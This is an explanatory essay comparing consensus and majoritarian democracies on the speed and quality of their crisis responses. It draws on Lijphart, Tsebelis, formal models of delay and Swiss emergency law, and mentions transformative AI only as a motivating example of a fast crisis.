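# Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies in Fast Crises: Speed, Quality of Response, and What They Imply for Governing Transformative AI

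## The two kinds of democracy and the claim that sharing power is slow

Democracies differ in how many people must agree before a government can act. In the United Kingdom, a single party usually holds most seats in the House of Commons and fills the whole cabinet, so what its leaders agree on normally becomes law. In Switzerland, seven ministers from several parties govern together, the cantons run much of public administration, and two equally powerful chambers must both pass every statute. Political scientists call the British system majoritarian democracy, in which the rules give most power to whoever wins a bare majority or plurality (the largest share, even if under half), typically one party. They call the Swiss system consensus democracy, in which the rules spread power widely through multiparty cabinets, proportional elections, federalism or organised bargaining with interest groups.

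Many people who grant that consensus democracy is fairer also believe that it is slow, and that this slowness is dangerous in fast crises such as epidemics, bank runs and sudden fuel shortages. The worry extends to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, because governments might have only weeks or months to respond to it. If sharing power does slow emergency responses, a country has a reason to concentrate authority in advance. Otherwise, doing so would reduce minorities' say in government without making its response faster.

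### Ten features on two dimensions

The standard account of the distinction comes from *Patterns of Democracy* by the political scientist Arend Lijphart (2012), who starts by asking whose wishes a government should follow when the people disagree. Majoritarians say the majority's, while supporters of consensus democracy say those of as many people as possible and treat a bare majority as the minimum. Lijphart derived ten institutional differences from these two answers, and each difference is a scale on which a country can stand at either end or anywhere in between.

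| Feature | Majoritarian end | Consensus end |
|---|---|---|
| **Executives-parties dimension** | | |
| Cabinet | One party with a bare majority | Broad coalition |
| Cabinet and parliament | Cabinet dominates | Balance of power |
| Party system | Two parties | Many parties |
| Elections | Disproportional, winner takes the seat | Seats in proportion to votes |
| Interest groups | Free-for-all competition | Coordinated bargaining ("corporatism") |
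| **Federal-unitary dimension** | | |
| Levels of government | Unitary and centralised | Federal and decentralised |
| Legislature | One chamber | Two equally strong, differently constituted chambers |
| Constitution | A simple majority can amend it | Only extraordinary majorities can amend it |
| Constitutional review | Parliament has the final word | A high court can strike down laws |
| Central bank | Depends on the executive | Independent |

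*Westminster Model of Democracy* and the chapters that follow it (Lijphart, 2012) derive the grouping from measurements of all ten features in 36 democracies between 1945 and 2010. Features within a group tended to occur together, but only one of the 25 correlations between features in different groups was statistically significant. Knowing that a country has coalition cabinets, for example, barely helps predict whether it is federal.

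Lijphart based his explanation on a distinction made by Robert Goodin. Under the executives-parties features, politicians hold power jointly, so ministers or negotiators from different parties sit in the same room and answer for the result together. Under the federal-unitary features, separate institutions each hold part of the power. Both arrangements add veto players, which are people, parties or bodies that must agree before a policy can change. George Tsebelis, who built a formal theory on the idea, separates partisan veto players, such as the parties in a coalition, from institutional ones, such as an upper house. This difference affects speed. Switzerland's seven ministers can finish an argument in an evening because they can all meet in one room, which its two chambers and twenty-six cantons and half-cantons cannot do.

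Lijphart scored each country by how many standard deviations it was from the average of the 36. The scores in the middle column below come from his earlier edition, which covers 1945 to 1996, as reprinted in *Lijphart versus Lijphart* (Andeweg, 2001). A plus sign means consensus.

| Country | Executives-parties dimension | Federal-unitary dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | +1.77 | Strongly federal, over 1.5 deviations from the centre |
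| Denmark | +1.25 | Unitary |
| Netherlands | +1.23 | Between the Nordic countries and Switzerland |
| Norway | +0.63 | Unitary |
| Sweden, Finland, Iceland | Consensus side | Unitary |
| United Kingdom | −1.21 | Unitary |
| United States | Majoritarian side, not extreme | Strongly federal, almost 2.5 deviations from the centre |

Switzerland comes closest to a pure case of consensus democracy. Lijphart (2012), in *The Consensus Model of Democracy*, found that it departs from the consensus pattern on only one of ten features, because its supreme court cannot strike down federal laws. Between 1959 and 2003, the four main parties divided the seven seats on the Federal Council, the national executive, by a fixed formula of 2:2:2:1. Parliament elects the councillors for four years and cannot dismiss them during that term, so the government can lose a vote in a crisis without falling. The council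 is also much smaller than a British cabinet, which usually has more than twenty members, so including more parties in a government doesn't necessarily mean that more people have to talk before it acts.

The United States fits neither the majoritarian nor the consensus type. It has the majoritarian features of two large parties, single-winner elections and a president who alone holds executive power. But voters choose the president and Congress separately, the two are roughly balanced in power, and the states hold powers of their own. *Taking the multidimensionality of democracy seriously* (Bernauer, Bühlmann and colleagues, 2015) uses four types instead of two. It classes the US as majoritarian and decentralised, the UK as majoritarian and unitary, Sweden as proportional and unitary, and Switzerland as proportional and decentralised. In a comparison of crises, a deadlock between the US president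 and Congress is therefore evidence about divided institutions and has little bearing on whether coalition cabinets are slow.

Nordic minority cabinets also blur the line between the two kinds of democracy. Their parties hold less than half of the seats and look for votes elsewhere. They form easily in Scandinavia because parliament only has to tolerate a new cabinet, not vote it into office. Sweden has often had a one-party cabinet but seldom a one-party majority. Lijphart counts minority cabinets as power-sharing, relying on a study by Kaare Strøm, who found that only 11 percent of those he examined had a promise of support firm enough to make them majority governments in practice. The rest had to bargain from issue to issue. This classification makes sense for ordinary legislation, but it may mislead in the first days of an emergency, because a one-party minority cabinet that can act under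 existing law doesn't have to persuade anyone outside the party until it needs a vote.

Britain has sometimes shared power. Labour governed without a majority for parts of the 1970s, and in 2010 the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats formed the first coalition since the Second World War. The wartime coalition is a more telling case, because Winston Churchill governed with Labour and the Liberals even though the Conservatives had a clear majority in the Commons. Ian Budge and Valentine Herman studied 21 countries between 1945 and 1978 to see whether such behaviour is general. Of the cabinets formed while the democratic system faced an immediate threat, 72 percent were broad coalitions of the parties loyal to it. Politicians in the gravest emergencies have tended to widen their governments, which suggests they did not believe that every extra partner causes dangerous delay, although they may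 have accepted some delay for the sake of national unity.

The scores are also averages over decades, so they may not describe the government in office when a crisis begins. New Zealand counts as majoritarian on the long average, but it adopted proportional representation in 1996, and coalition or minority cabinets became common. The UK became more majoritarian after 1980. Switzerland may also have moved away from consensus. The expert country report of the Sustainable Governance Indicators (SGI 2019) described political polarisation that was weakening consensus democracy there, including the willingness to compromise that underlies the older scores.

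### The claim and the reply

The idea that concentrated power governs better seemed so logical that people long accepted it without much testing, as Lijphart (2012) remarks in *Effective Government and Policy-Making*. Woodrow Wilson, before he became president, wanted the United States to adopt British-style parliamentary government. A. Lawrence Lowell wrote in 1896 that effective policy needs one-party majority cabinets, and he treated this as an "axiom". Bernauer and colleagues, drawing on Manfred Schmidt, describe a version of the argument for emergencies, in which a cabinet with few restraints should be able to react swiftly and change course when a crisis comes suddenly.

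The strongest version of the argument that sharing power is slow compares two kinds of government. In the first, a handful of ministers from one party decide. None of them gains by holding out for a concession, because they will face the voters together. Their majority passes whatever law they need, officials receive a single instruction, and if the measure fails, the same few people can reverse it the following week. In the second, parties share power, and each must accept that a crisis exists, agree on a remedy and agree on who pays. Any of them can demand something unrelated in return for its consent, and regional governments and a second chamber can then reopen the bargain. Several of these talks may go on at once, but the decision has to wait for the slowest. Such a delay is tolerable in pension reform, but in an outbreak whose cases double every three days, a week of negotiation leaves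 five times as many cases.

Lijphart accepts that majoritarian governments may decide faster, but he argues that fast decisions need not be wise. His example is the poll tax, a local tax introduced by Margaret Thatcher's government that almost everyone now regards as a disaster. He thinks slower, more careful debate would very probably have stopped it. He also cites S. E. Finer's argument that managing an economy takes a steady hand more than a strong one. When power swings between two parties, policy can change sharply with each election, while coalitions tend to hold a centrist line. Lijphart adds that a policy with broad agreement behind it is more likely to survive implementation than one imposed on important groups against their will.

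These points don't all apply equally well to a fast crisis. The poll tax was a planned reform, so its failure shows the harm of skipping debate when there was time for one. Finer's point about a steady hand concerns years of economic management. The point about implementation applies best, because emergency measures usually depend on the cooperation of people whom no cabinet can watch. The end of the poll tax also favours the majoritarian side. Council tax replaced it in 1993, three years after it had reached England and Wales, and the governing party could drop it without a coalition partner's permission.

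### What the performance record covers

Lijphart then compared the two kinds of democracy on 17 measures of how well they govern, including corruption, growth, inflation, unemployment, budget balances, and expert ratings of government effectiveness and the rule of law. For each measure, he estimated the effect of a country's position on the executives-parties dimension, controlling for its level of development and population size and excluding extreme cases. The average consensus democracy and the average majoritarian one are about two standard deviations apart on this dimension, so doubling each estimated coefficient gives the typical gap in performance.

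Consensus democracies did better on 16 of the 17 measures, and Lijphart counts nine of those advantages as statistically significant. They scored about 0.25 points higher on government effectiveness, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5, and had inflation nearly three percentage points lower. Denmark, Finland and Switzerland had the highest effectiveness scores. Majoritarian democracies led only on growth per head from 1991 to 2009, by about 0.3 points a year, a difference that chance could explain. Consensus democracies also did better on five further measures of political violence and instability, after Lijphart added a control for how divided each society is. Lijphart then reran all 22 regressions for the federal-unitary dimension and found almost no effect in either direction.

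The result is weaker than the count of nine makes it look. Lijphart used one-tailed tests, which assume in advance that any real effect favours consensus democracy. Under the stricter two-tailed test at the same 5 percent level, only four of his results are significant, all of them measures of inflation over overlapping periods. His stated conclusion is cautious enough that it still holds. He concludes that the evidence does not prove consensus democracies are better policy-makers in general, but does refute the belief that majoritarian ones are.

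But that belief was about governing in general, and the test mostly covers normal times. The expert ratings are averages for 1996 to 2009. Growth and inflation are averages over as many as 29 years, and the 2008 financial crisis accounts for only one or two of them. The raters' definition of government effectiveness covers the quality of public services, the civil service and policy-making, with no separate score for reacting to a shock. A country that governs very well in ordinary years could handle a two-week crisis very badly without changing any of these numbers much.

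Bernauer and colleagues repeated the exercise with a different set of 33 more developed democracies and newer indices. They expected Sweden's combination of proportional elections and a unitary state to work best and the United States' system to work worst. Proportional and unitary democracies did represent their citizens best, but the four types differed little in government capability, a measure of the resources and conditions governments have for carrying out their policies. The measurements covered 2002 to 2007, which was also a quiet period. Together, the two studies remove any presumption that power-sharing governments are generally less competent, but they don't settle whether those governments are slower in a crisis.

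### What fast and good mean

Speed has at least three parts, and power-sharing institutions may affect them to different degrees. The recognition lag is the time from the first warning until the government accepts that there is a crisis. The decision lag runs from then until a binding decision, and the delivery lag runs from the decision until the measure takes effect. The veto-player argument is mainly about the decision lag, and it applies with full force only when the government must follow its normal procedure. Many countries have emergency powers that let the executive act first, with parliament or the courts reviewing later.

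Recognition depends more on who hears a warning and who dares to repeat it. Having several parties in government could slow recognition, because each has to be convinced, or speed it up, because a warning that one minister ignores may reach another. Either kind of democracy could also be faster at delivery. A central government can send one order to everybody, while a federal one may already have the local offices and goodwill to carry it out. A decision made in two days does not help people in danger quickly if delivery takes two months.

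Quality needs its own criteria, or else every quick decision will look like a good one. Five matter here:

- Harm avoided: the deaths, bankruptcies or shortages that the response prevented, compared with what would have happened without it.
- Cost: what the response took from people in money, liberty or lost schooling.
- Fit to the problem: whether the measure addressed the actual cause and reached the people most at risk.
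- Correction of errors: how soon the government noticed a mistake and changed the policy.
- Public consent: whether people accepted the measures, complied with them and still trusted their institutions afterwards.

These do not always go together. A very strict policy may prevent much harm but impose burdens that a milder one would have avoided, and a popular policy may address the wrong problem.

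Andeweg is the most serious academic critic of consensus democracy on correction and consent, arguing that it is strong on inclusion but weak on accountability. An opposition that hopes to replace the government has good reason to watch it and tell voters what went wrong. In an oversized coalition, most potential critics are in office, and voters cannot easily tell which party to blame for an unpopular policy. Where society no longer has the deep divisions that justify sharing power, he expects frustrated voters to turn to parties that oppose the system itself. In the 1990s the populist right averaged 22 percent of the vote in consensual Austria and had no measurable support in majoritarian Britain. The pattern has large exceptions, though, as the populist right averaged 14.2 percent in majoritarian France and 1.8 percent in the consensual Netherlands.

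In *The Quality of Democracy and a "Kinder, Gentler" Democracy*, Lijphart (2012) answers that cabinets change more often in consensus systems than in majoritarian ones, though he admits that usually only some of the parties change. He also found that citizens of consensus democracies were more satisfied with how their democracy works. That finding rests on 17 countries in one period and 19 in another, and is significant only at the weakest level he accepts. Neither scholar examined consent to emergency measures, where a broad coalition might help a lot and having no opposition might do real damage.

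### Few countries, many differences

Even if consensus democracies responded faster or slower in some crisis, it would be hard to attribute the difference to their institutions, because countries did not receive those institutions at random. Lijphart found that British political heritage alone explains 23 percent of the variation on the executives-parties dimension, and that the depth of a society's religious, linguistic and ethnic divisions adds another 9 percentage points. Countries with large populations are also more likely to be federal. Each of these conditions could affect a crisis response in ways unrelated to vetoes.

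Causation may also run the other way. Peter Katzenstein and Ronald Rogowski argued that small countries adopted proportional representation and corporatist bargaining to make up for their weakness in world trade. If so, countries that share power may have learned to coordinate under outside pressure before they adopted these institutions, and a good crisis record would reflect that habit as much as the institutions. Lijphart also dropped Colombia, Venezuela and Papua New Guinea from his second edition because they were no longer free and democratic. A study of lasting democracies will tend to leave out any system whose failures help to end democracy.

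The usual remedy is to control for the other differences, but there are too few countries to do this well. With 33 countries, Bernauer and colleagues could fit only two control variables into each model. A closer comparison covers Switzerland, the Netherlands, the five Nordic countries, Britain and the United States. Only the last two are majoritarian, so anything else they share, such as their size or their place in world finance, looks like an effect of majoritarian rule. The Nordic countries are neighbours that watch and copy one another, so they provide fewer than five independent pieces of evidence. A single crisis also shows each country under only one leader, whose temperament can affect the response more than the constitution does.

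For this reason, it is better to study several crises than one, especially when the same country faced them under different kinds of government. Dated records such as minutes, cabinet papers and inquiry evidence help even more. A correlation between coalition government and late action cannot show what caused the delay, but these records sometimes show whether ministers were bargaining with coalition partners, waiting for advice, or not yet convinced by the warning.

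## Formal models of delay under shared power

Theorists have used mathematical models to propose several reasons why sharing power might cause delay and to specify the conditions under which it would. Others have used the same methods to argue that adding decision-makers can make a government quicker to adapt.

### The shrinking set of acceptable changes

The best-known argument concerns veto players. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines the winset as the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo, the policy already in force. Suppose the parties must set a fuel tax on a scale from 0 to 10, the tax is now 2, and each party prefers whichever level is closer to its ideal. A party whose ideal is 5 will accept anything between 2 and 8, while a party whose ideal is 3 will accept only 2 to 4. If both must agree, the winset is the range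 from 2 to 4. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

A third party whose ideal is 4 would make no difference, because it would accept everything that the first two accept. Tsebelis says that they "absorb" it. A third party whose ideal is 1 would block every increase, and since the other two would block every cut, the tax could not change. The distance between the parties therefore matters as well as their number. When President Mitterrand of France shared power with a right-wing parliamentary majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority had to pass the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws. A president from the majority's own side would have added no obstacle.

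In an earlier article, *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) counted several veto players in coalitions, presidential systems and federations, but only one in Westminster systems and single-party minority governments. By his count, a typical Swedish cabinet is closer to a British one than Lijphart's classification suggests.

The size of the winset shows how much policy can change, which is different from how long the change takes, though the two are probably related. Tsebelis points out that European governments completed the single market within five years after the Single European Act of 1987 moved them from unanimity to qualified majority voting. He also argues that coalitions of many ideologically distant parties adapt badly to shocks and so tend to fall sooner. But a shock can also enlarge the winset by making the status quo worse for everyone. If a sudden shortage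 raised the two parties' ideal fuel taxes from 3 and 5 to 7 and 9, both would accept any increase on the scale. The theory predicts paralysis only when the parties still want to move in different directions after the shock, or when one of them is content with the status quo. It doesn't explain on its own why parties that all want to stop a crisis might still fail to do so.

### A partner who fears that the measure will stay

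Andersson and Lindvall (2018), in *Crises, Investments, and Political Institutions*, offer an explanation for delay that works even if bargaining takes no time. Their model has two parties, A and B, and two periods. The government sets one policy, such as the strictness of bank regulation, as a number between 0 and 1. The parties want different levels, but both want the policy to be of high quality, meaning well designed and efficiently run. A party's benefit in each period is the policy's quality multiplied by one minus the squared distance between the policy and the party's ideal. Quality starts at 1.

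A crisis then threatens to cut quality by some share in both periods unless the government raises the policy to a critical level in the first. Under a majoritarian system, one party governs alone and sets whatever policy it likes. Under power sharing, one party proposes a policy and the other accepts or refuses it. If it refuses, the old policy, which lies exactly halfway between the two parties' ideals, stays in place. At the start of the second period, there is an even chance that the other party takes over the government or, under power sharing, the right to propose.

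A single-party government can drop an emergency measure whenever it wants after the crisis, but a coalition can be locked into one. The measure becomes the new status quo, and if it lies between the two parties' ideal policies, one party will always refuse to undo it. Before the measure passes, the party that likes it would promise to reverse it later, but nothing would hold the party to that promise. Its partner knows this and may refuse to act at all.

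For example, let party A's ideal policy be 0.8, party B's 0.2 and the status quo 0.5, so the distance between the parties, a, is 0.6. Suppose averting the crisis requires a policy of at least 0.75. If A governed alone, it would choose 0.8 with or without a crisis, which would avert the crisis. B is the reluctant party, and the distance d from its ideal to the required policy is 0.55.

If B governs alone and ignores the crisis, it can expect a total benefit of 1.82 before any damage: 1 in the first period and, on average, 0.82 in the second, when A may have taken over. If B raises the policy to 0.75, it loses d², or about 0.30, once. So B acts if the crisis would destroy at least 0.30/1.82 of policy quality, or about 17%. In general, this threshold is 2d²/(4 − a²).

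In a coalition, B starts from the compromise of 0.5, which also gives it 1.82 over the two periods, or 0.91 in each. Moving to 0.75 lowers B's payoff by only 0.21, because the compromise is already closer to the required policy. But B takes that loss in both periods, since A will refuse to move the policy back down. B therefore agrees only if the crisis would otherwise destroy at least (4d² − a²)/(4 − a²) of policy quality, or about 23%.

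The table below shows the smallest loss of quality at which each government would act. The first three columns of thresholds apply Andersson and Lindvall's formulas to these illustrative positions. The last column adds a sunset clause to their model and is not a result of their paper.

| Policy required | A alone | B alone | Coalition | Coalition with sunset clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Always acts | 6.7% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
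| 0.75 | Always acts | 17% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 27% | 34% | 22% |

When the crisis requires only 0.55, the coalition is readier to act than B alone. B has to move only slightly from the compromise, and even doubled, the loss from that move is smaller than the loss from moving all the way from 0.2. With these positions, the coalition has the lower threshold as long as the required policy is below about 0.62. Andersson and Lindvall conclude more generally that power sharing is sometimes better in crises that need small adjustments, and that single-party government is usually better when the adjustment is large.

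A majoritarian country's response depends on which party is in office when the crisis begins. If the required policy is 0.75 and the threatened loss is 20%, either A or B would act if governing alone, but the coalition would not. If the threatened loss is 10%, A would act and B would not, so a majoritarian country has an even chance of responding, while the coalition would again do nothing. Single-party government does best here when the party in power already favours the remedy.

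The order of proposals also affects the quality of the response. If B makes the offer, the coalition moves exactly as far as the crisis requires. If A makes it, A can ask for more, up to the point where B would rather suffer the crisis. With a required policy of 0.55 and a threatened loss of 10%, A could push the policy to about 0.63, and it would stay there. If A governed alone, it would go further, to 0.8, but a later B government could reverse the change.

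### What a sunset clause changes

Suppose the coalition could attach a sunset clause that ends the measure after the first period and restores the old policy of 0.5. B would then lose 0.21 once instead of twice, and its threshold would halve, from 23% to about 12%, which is lower than its threshold when it governs alone. Even with an unreliable clause, the coalition would act at a lower level of harm than B alone as long as B thought the measure had less than about a 42% chance of lasting past its end date.

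Andersson and Lindvall acknowledge that an end date would remove the commitment problem. They leave end dates out of their model because they consider sunset clauses rare, and because a temporary benefit soon gains defenders. Sunset clauses may be more common in emergency laws than in ordinary ones, however. The second reason applies more to subsidies than to restrictions such as curfews, which few people would campaign to keep.

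Lock-in also disappears when neither party wants to keep the measure. If the ideals are closer together, at 0.6 and 0.4, and the crisis requires 0.9, each party prefers the other's ideal to the emergency policy, so they can agree to abandon it afterwards. The coalition then acts at the same level of harm as B alone, about 13%, although A alone would act at about 5%. Fear of lock-in is therefore a plausible cause of delay over new bank regulation, which one party may have wanted for years, but a much less plausible cause of delay over closing schools, which no party wants to do for long.

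### Testing the assumptions

The model's result could depend on its assumptions of unanimity, a single chance to act and even odds of a change of power.

Unanimity is the model's most doubtful assumption. In the model, B can refuse with no consequence except the crisis itself. In a real coalition, a refusal may bring down the government, and Tsebelis accepts that a party which dislikes a policy but doesn't want a government crisis is not a veto player on that policy. A party that expects voters to punish it for walking out in an emergency can't easily hold out. Emergency powers can also remove the need for its consent, at least for the first few weeks, and so can majority voting in cabinet.

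The model contains no delay, because the coalition has a single chance to act and either averts the crisis or suffers it. If B could reconsider as the threat grew, its higher threshold would make it act later. If the expected harm doubled every three days, like the cases in an outbreak, going from 17% to 23% would take about a day and a half. The gap between the coalition and A would be much longer, because A acts at once. This illustrative calculation suggests that fear of lock-in would add little delay in a crisis that grows that fast, and much more in one that builds slowly.

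The odds of a change of power matter little for crises. In the example with a required policy of 0.75, B's threshold when governing alone would fall to 15% if it were certain to stay in office and rise to 18% if it were certain to lose. The coalition's threshold would stay at 23%, because the measure stays locked in no matter which party has the right to propose.

Andersson and Lindvall also limit the game to two periods. They accept that single-party systems might do relatively better in a game without an end, where parties can support cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating after a breach. But they argue that politicians don't plan for an infinite future, cannot be sure of facing the same opponents, and cannot credibly threaten never to cooperate again.

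### Lock-in as an advantage

The feature that makes coalitions hesitate in a crisis also helps them make long-term investments. In the second half of the paper, a government can accept a temporary loss of policy quality in return for a larger gain in the next period. A party governing alone bears the loss immediately, but a rival with different aims may be in power when the gain arrives. The party therefore values the gain less and invests only if the gain is at least 2/(2 − a²) times the loss.

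When the parties' ideals are 0.6 apart, a single-party government will make an investment that costs 20% of quality only if it returns at least 24%. If their ideals were at opposite ends of the scale, it would have to return 40%. A coalition makes every investment that returns more than it costs, because the proposer can shift the policy slightly towards its own ideal without leaving its partner worse off overall, and both parties know that the bargain will survive into the next period.

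The odds of a change of power matter a great deal here. A party certain to keep office would make every worthwhile investment, just as a coalition does, while one certain to lose it would reject any investment returning less than 31% in the same example. The advantage of coalitions should therefore be largest where two hostile parties alternate often, and small where one party stays in power for decades.

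Andersson and Lindvall use value-added tax as an example, since it takes years of administrative work before its benefits arrive. Denmark introduced a broad one in 1967, Germany in 1968, and the Netherlands and Sweden in 1969, while the United States still has no federal equivalent. France, which they class as semi-majoritarian, also had one by 1968. These few dates cannot show that power sharing led countries to adopt the tax.

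Preparing for emergencies is an investment in this sense. A stockpile of medicines or a reserve of fuel costs money today and is useful later, perhaps under another government. If the argument holds, power-sharing countries should enter crises better prepared, and the shorter delivery lag could offset their slower decisions. Andersson and Lindvall conclude that the better constitution depends on which problem is more common. In their calculations, concentrated power does better only where crises are likely, and its advantage is clearest when the required change is large and the parties are far apart.

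### Waiting for someone else to pay

A partner may also hold out because it hopes that another will bear the cost. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) models why governments let debt and inflation grow for years when everyone agrees that this cannot continue. In the model, two groups must share the new taxes that would end the deficit, and whichever gives in first pays more than half. Until then, inflation and other wasteful ways of raising money hurt both. Each group knows its own losses but not the other's.

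At every moment, each group weighs the losses from holding out a little longer against the tax it would save if its rival conceded, multiplied by the chance that the rival concedes in that time. Waiting is worthwhile at first because the rival may be suffering badly. As time passes without a concession, each group learns that the other is less vulnerable than it might have been, until the more vulnerable group concedes. Economists call this a war of attrition. It requires both conflict and uncertainty. If everyone knew which group was suffering more, that group would concede immediately, since waiting could only add to its losses.

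Alesina and Drazen found episodes that fit their model. Raymond Poincaré's successful French programme of 1926 closely resembled his failed one of 1924. The Israeli government had rejected many of the measures in its July 1985 plan before it adopted them under a national unity cabinet. In Britain after the First World War, the Conservatives were dominant enough to stabilise the budget quickly, in a way that suited their own voters.

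In the model, the war of attrition ends sooner when delay is more costly, which fits the observation that hyperinflation is easier to stop than inflation that is merely high. A crisis whose costs mount daily should therefore produce a shorter standoff than a slowly growing deficit. Standoffs last longer when the burden is divided more unequally, and if the groups split it equally, they settle at once. A government can shorten the standoff by agreeing beforehand who will pay, for instance through a standing compensation fund. A sunset clause would help less, because the losing side objects to its share of the cost, not to how long the policy lasts.

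Governments that share power can also avoid delay by letting the executive act by decree. In 1923 the German parliament passed an Enabling Act that let Gustav Stresemann's government, formed as a grand coalition of right and left, adopt fiscal measures without new legislation. So parties that share power do not always have to finish bargaining before the government acts, though in this case conservatives had become the stronger side and the government's policy favoured them.

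The contestants in the model are social groups, so a war of attrition can also break out under a one-party cabinet if unions or regions can obstruct its plans. Still, Alesina and Drazen suggest that countries will stabilise sooner if their institutions make it harder for opponents to block a programme. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) found support for this in *Who Adjusts and When?*, a later test on a large sample of countries. Governments were more likely to end large deficits or inflation during a crisis, just after taking office, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. Presidential systems, and united governments with large majorities, also did so more often. These findings support the majoritarian side, as do several studies of financial crises that Andersson and Lindvall cite. The 2006 study, though, covers budget politics over months and years, where the parties have plenty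 of time to wait each other out.

### More veto players and more adaptable policy

The next argument reverses the prediction of veto-player theory by considering what politicians expect to happen after they lose office. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein 2010) models three players who want different things and a table with either two or three seats. Everyone at the table must agree. The players at the table today can write their policy into a constitution or a treaty so that nobody can change it later. With two seats, each player at the table has a one in three chance of exclusion next time. If future shocks are likely to be small, the players will prefer to fix the policy, which will then fail to adapt when a shock does come. With three seats, nobody fears exclusion, so the players leave the policy open to change.

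Their second model repeats indefinitely. In each period a shock hits one sector, and everyone would gain if the whole budget went there. The proposing party is tempted to take the money for itself, but it needs the other veto players' consent and must share the takings with them. Adding veto players therefore makes cheating less profitable, which makes it easier to sustain an agreement to help whichever sector has been hit.

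This cooperation relies on the threat that a breach will end cooperation forever, a kind of threat that Andersson and Lindvall find implausible. Their objection is weaker for Switzerland, whose four main parties governed together for decades and could be fairly sure of meeting again. The argument about rigid rules doesn't depend on such threats, but it concerns decisions made long before a crisis. A majoritarian government that binds its successors with rigid rules could leave them unable to react quickly, even if they have few people to consult.

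The supporting evidence is modest. After controlling for income, region and legal tradition, Tommasi and colleagues found no negative correlation across countries between the number of veto players and how well policy adapts. They also describe Chile as both more stable and more adaptable than Argentina. The lack of a negative correlation weakens the claim that veto players always hinder adaptation, but the study measures the adaptability of policy in general, not how fast governments acted in emergencies.

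Veto players may also improve the content of a decision. Gehlbach and Malesky (2010), in *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform*, show formally that several veto players can make reform easier by weakening special interests that profit from a bad version of the reform. Their model also predicts fewer reversals. In *Veto Players and Policy Development*, co-written by Alex Hirsch, a veto player who benefits from the status quo can force a skilled and determined reformer to produce a better proposal. This works only if the veto player is fairly moderate, since extreme ones cause gridlock. Both arguments apply better to tax reform or privatisation than to an epidemic, where the harm done during the weeks needed to prepare a better proposal may outweigh the improvement.

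### Several authorities and one warning

All of these models begin after everyone has recognised the problem. Olga Shvetsova, a political scientist at Binghamton University, starts earlier, at the point where a warning might be missed. In *Institutional Origins of Protective COVID-19 Public Health Policy Responses*, Shvetsova, Zhirnov and colleagues (2020) argue that a system is more likely to respond quickly if it has several channels of information and several authorities able to make policy. They call this redundancy, and examine their claim with data from 64 countries. Micale (2022), in *Research suggests the strength of democracy in times of crisis*, reports that Shvetsova explains redundancy as a decision tree in which a warning either reaches an authority or fails to. A unitary democracy has many sources of warnings but only one authority to receive them, while a federation has many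 of both, so if the national government fails to respond, a state or a city still may.

Shvetsova, Catalano and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Error and Policy Rescue in COVID-19 Responses*, argue that citizens in a federation may still receive the right policy when some levels of government choose the wrong one. In a unitary state, an error at the centre delays the response for everyone. Binghamton University's page on the project summarises the idea as "many cooks may be better than few", because they can correct one another.

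Adding authorities speeds up the first response when each can act separately and slows it down when each can block. Suppose each of three authorities independently has a 60% chance of recognising a threat and being willing to act within a week. If any one of them may act alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If all three must agree, the chance that they act within the week is 0.6³, or about 22%. Veto-player theory describes the second rule, so it doesn't conflict with faster responses under the first.

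The gain depends on the authorities having independent information. If all three rely on the same national health agency, they will all miss a danger that the agency misses, which is why Shvetsova and colleagues stress separate channels of information as well as separate powers. More authorities also mean more false alarms. If each of the three independently has a 5% chance of overreacting to a harmless signal, the chance that at least one does is about 14%, though a city's mistake affects far fewer people than a national government's. An early local response likewise protects only the people who live there, and a city cannot guarantee a country's bank deposits.

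A government that is able to act may also not want to. According to Micale's report, Shvetsova thinks politicians want protective measures but would rather someone else impose them, so sharing responsibility among parties and branches of government makes unpopular decisions easier. This is plausible when the parties decide together and share the blame. But when separate governments can each act, the same reluctance could make each wait for another to go first, as in a war of attrition.

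Most power-sharing countries require several actors to agree on some decisions and let one actor take others alone. The parties in a coalition generally have to agree on a new law, as do Switzerland's two chambers. But where the law lets the Swiss cantons act on their own, having more cantons makes it more likely that at least one will respond to the first warning.

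## Emergency law: how shared-power systems act first and review later

The models of delay mostly assume that a government must get the usual approvals before it acts. Under emergency law, a veto player can no longer prevent a measure but may still be able to end it. Countries differ in who may act alone, for how long, and who can stop the action.

### Switzerland: ordinance first, referendum last

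Article 185(3) of the Swiss constitution lets the Federal Council issue ordinances on its own authority to counter actual or imminent serious disruptions of public order or security. Article 184(3) gives it a similar power to protect the country's interests, mainly in foreign policy. In a 2024 report to parliament, *Anwendung von Notrecht* ("Use of Emergency Law"), the council interprets both clauses as allowing it to depart from existing statutes and, in some circumstances, from parts of the constitution. Its measures must be proportionate, cannot touch the core of fundamental rights, and should rarely override a law that parliament wrote for that kind of crisis.

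Under these clauses, the two chambers, the cantons and the voters have no say before an ordinance takes effect. The seven ministers must still decide together, but they can settle disagreements by majority vote, so no single party can block an ordinance. Emergency law therefore suspends the Swiss vetoes on Lijphart's federal-unitary dimension but keeps power-sharing within the cabinet.

Parliament tightened the rules after the council used these powers on its own in 2001, when the airline Swissair stopped flying, and in 2008, when the bank UBS needed capital. Since 2011, an ordinance under Article 185 has expired after six months unless the council has by then sent parliament a bill to replace it, and it also expires if parliament rejects that bill. Ordinances under Article 184 can run for four years, and the council may extend them once. When the council rules on a single case instead of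 issuing a general ordinance, the *Government and Administration Organisation Act* (1997) requires it to inform parliament within 24 hours.

The six-month rule eases the fear of lock-in, since a measure expires if nobody sends parliament a bill in that time. The protection is incomplete because an ordinance stays in force while parliament debates the bill, and a majority can then turn the measure into ordinary law.

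The Epidemics Act of 2012 adds a separate set of powers with three levels. In normal times the cantons lead. In a "special situation" the Federal Council may order certain measures after consulting the cantons, whose views do not bind it. In an "extraordinary situation" it may order whatever is necessary for the whole country without consulting them first. The Federal Council declared an extraordinary situation on 16 March 2020. The day before, the leaders of parliament had cancelled the last week of the spring session, and the chambers did not meet again until 4 May, so the Federal Council governed for seven weeks with almost no formal check.

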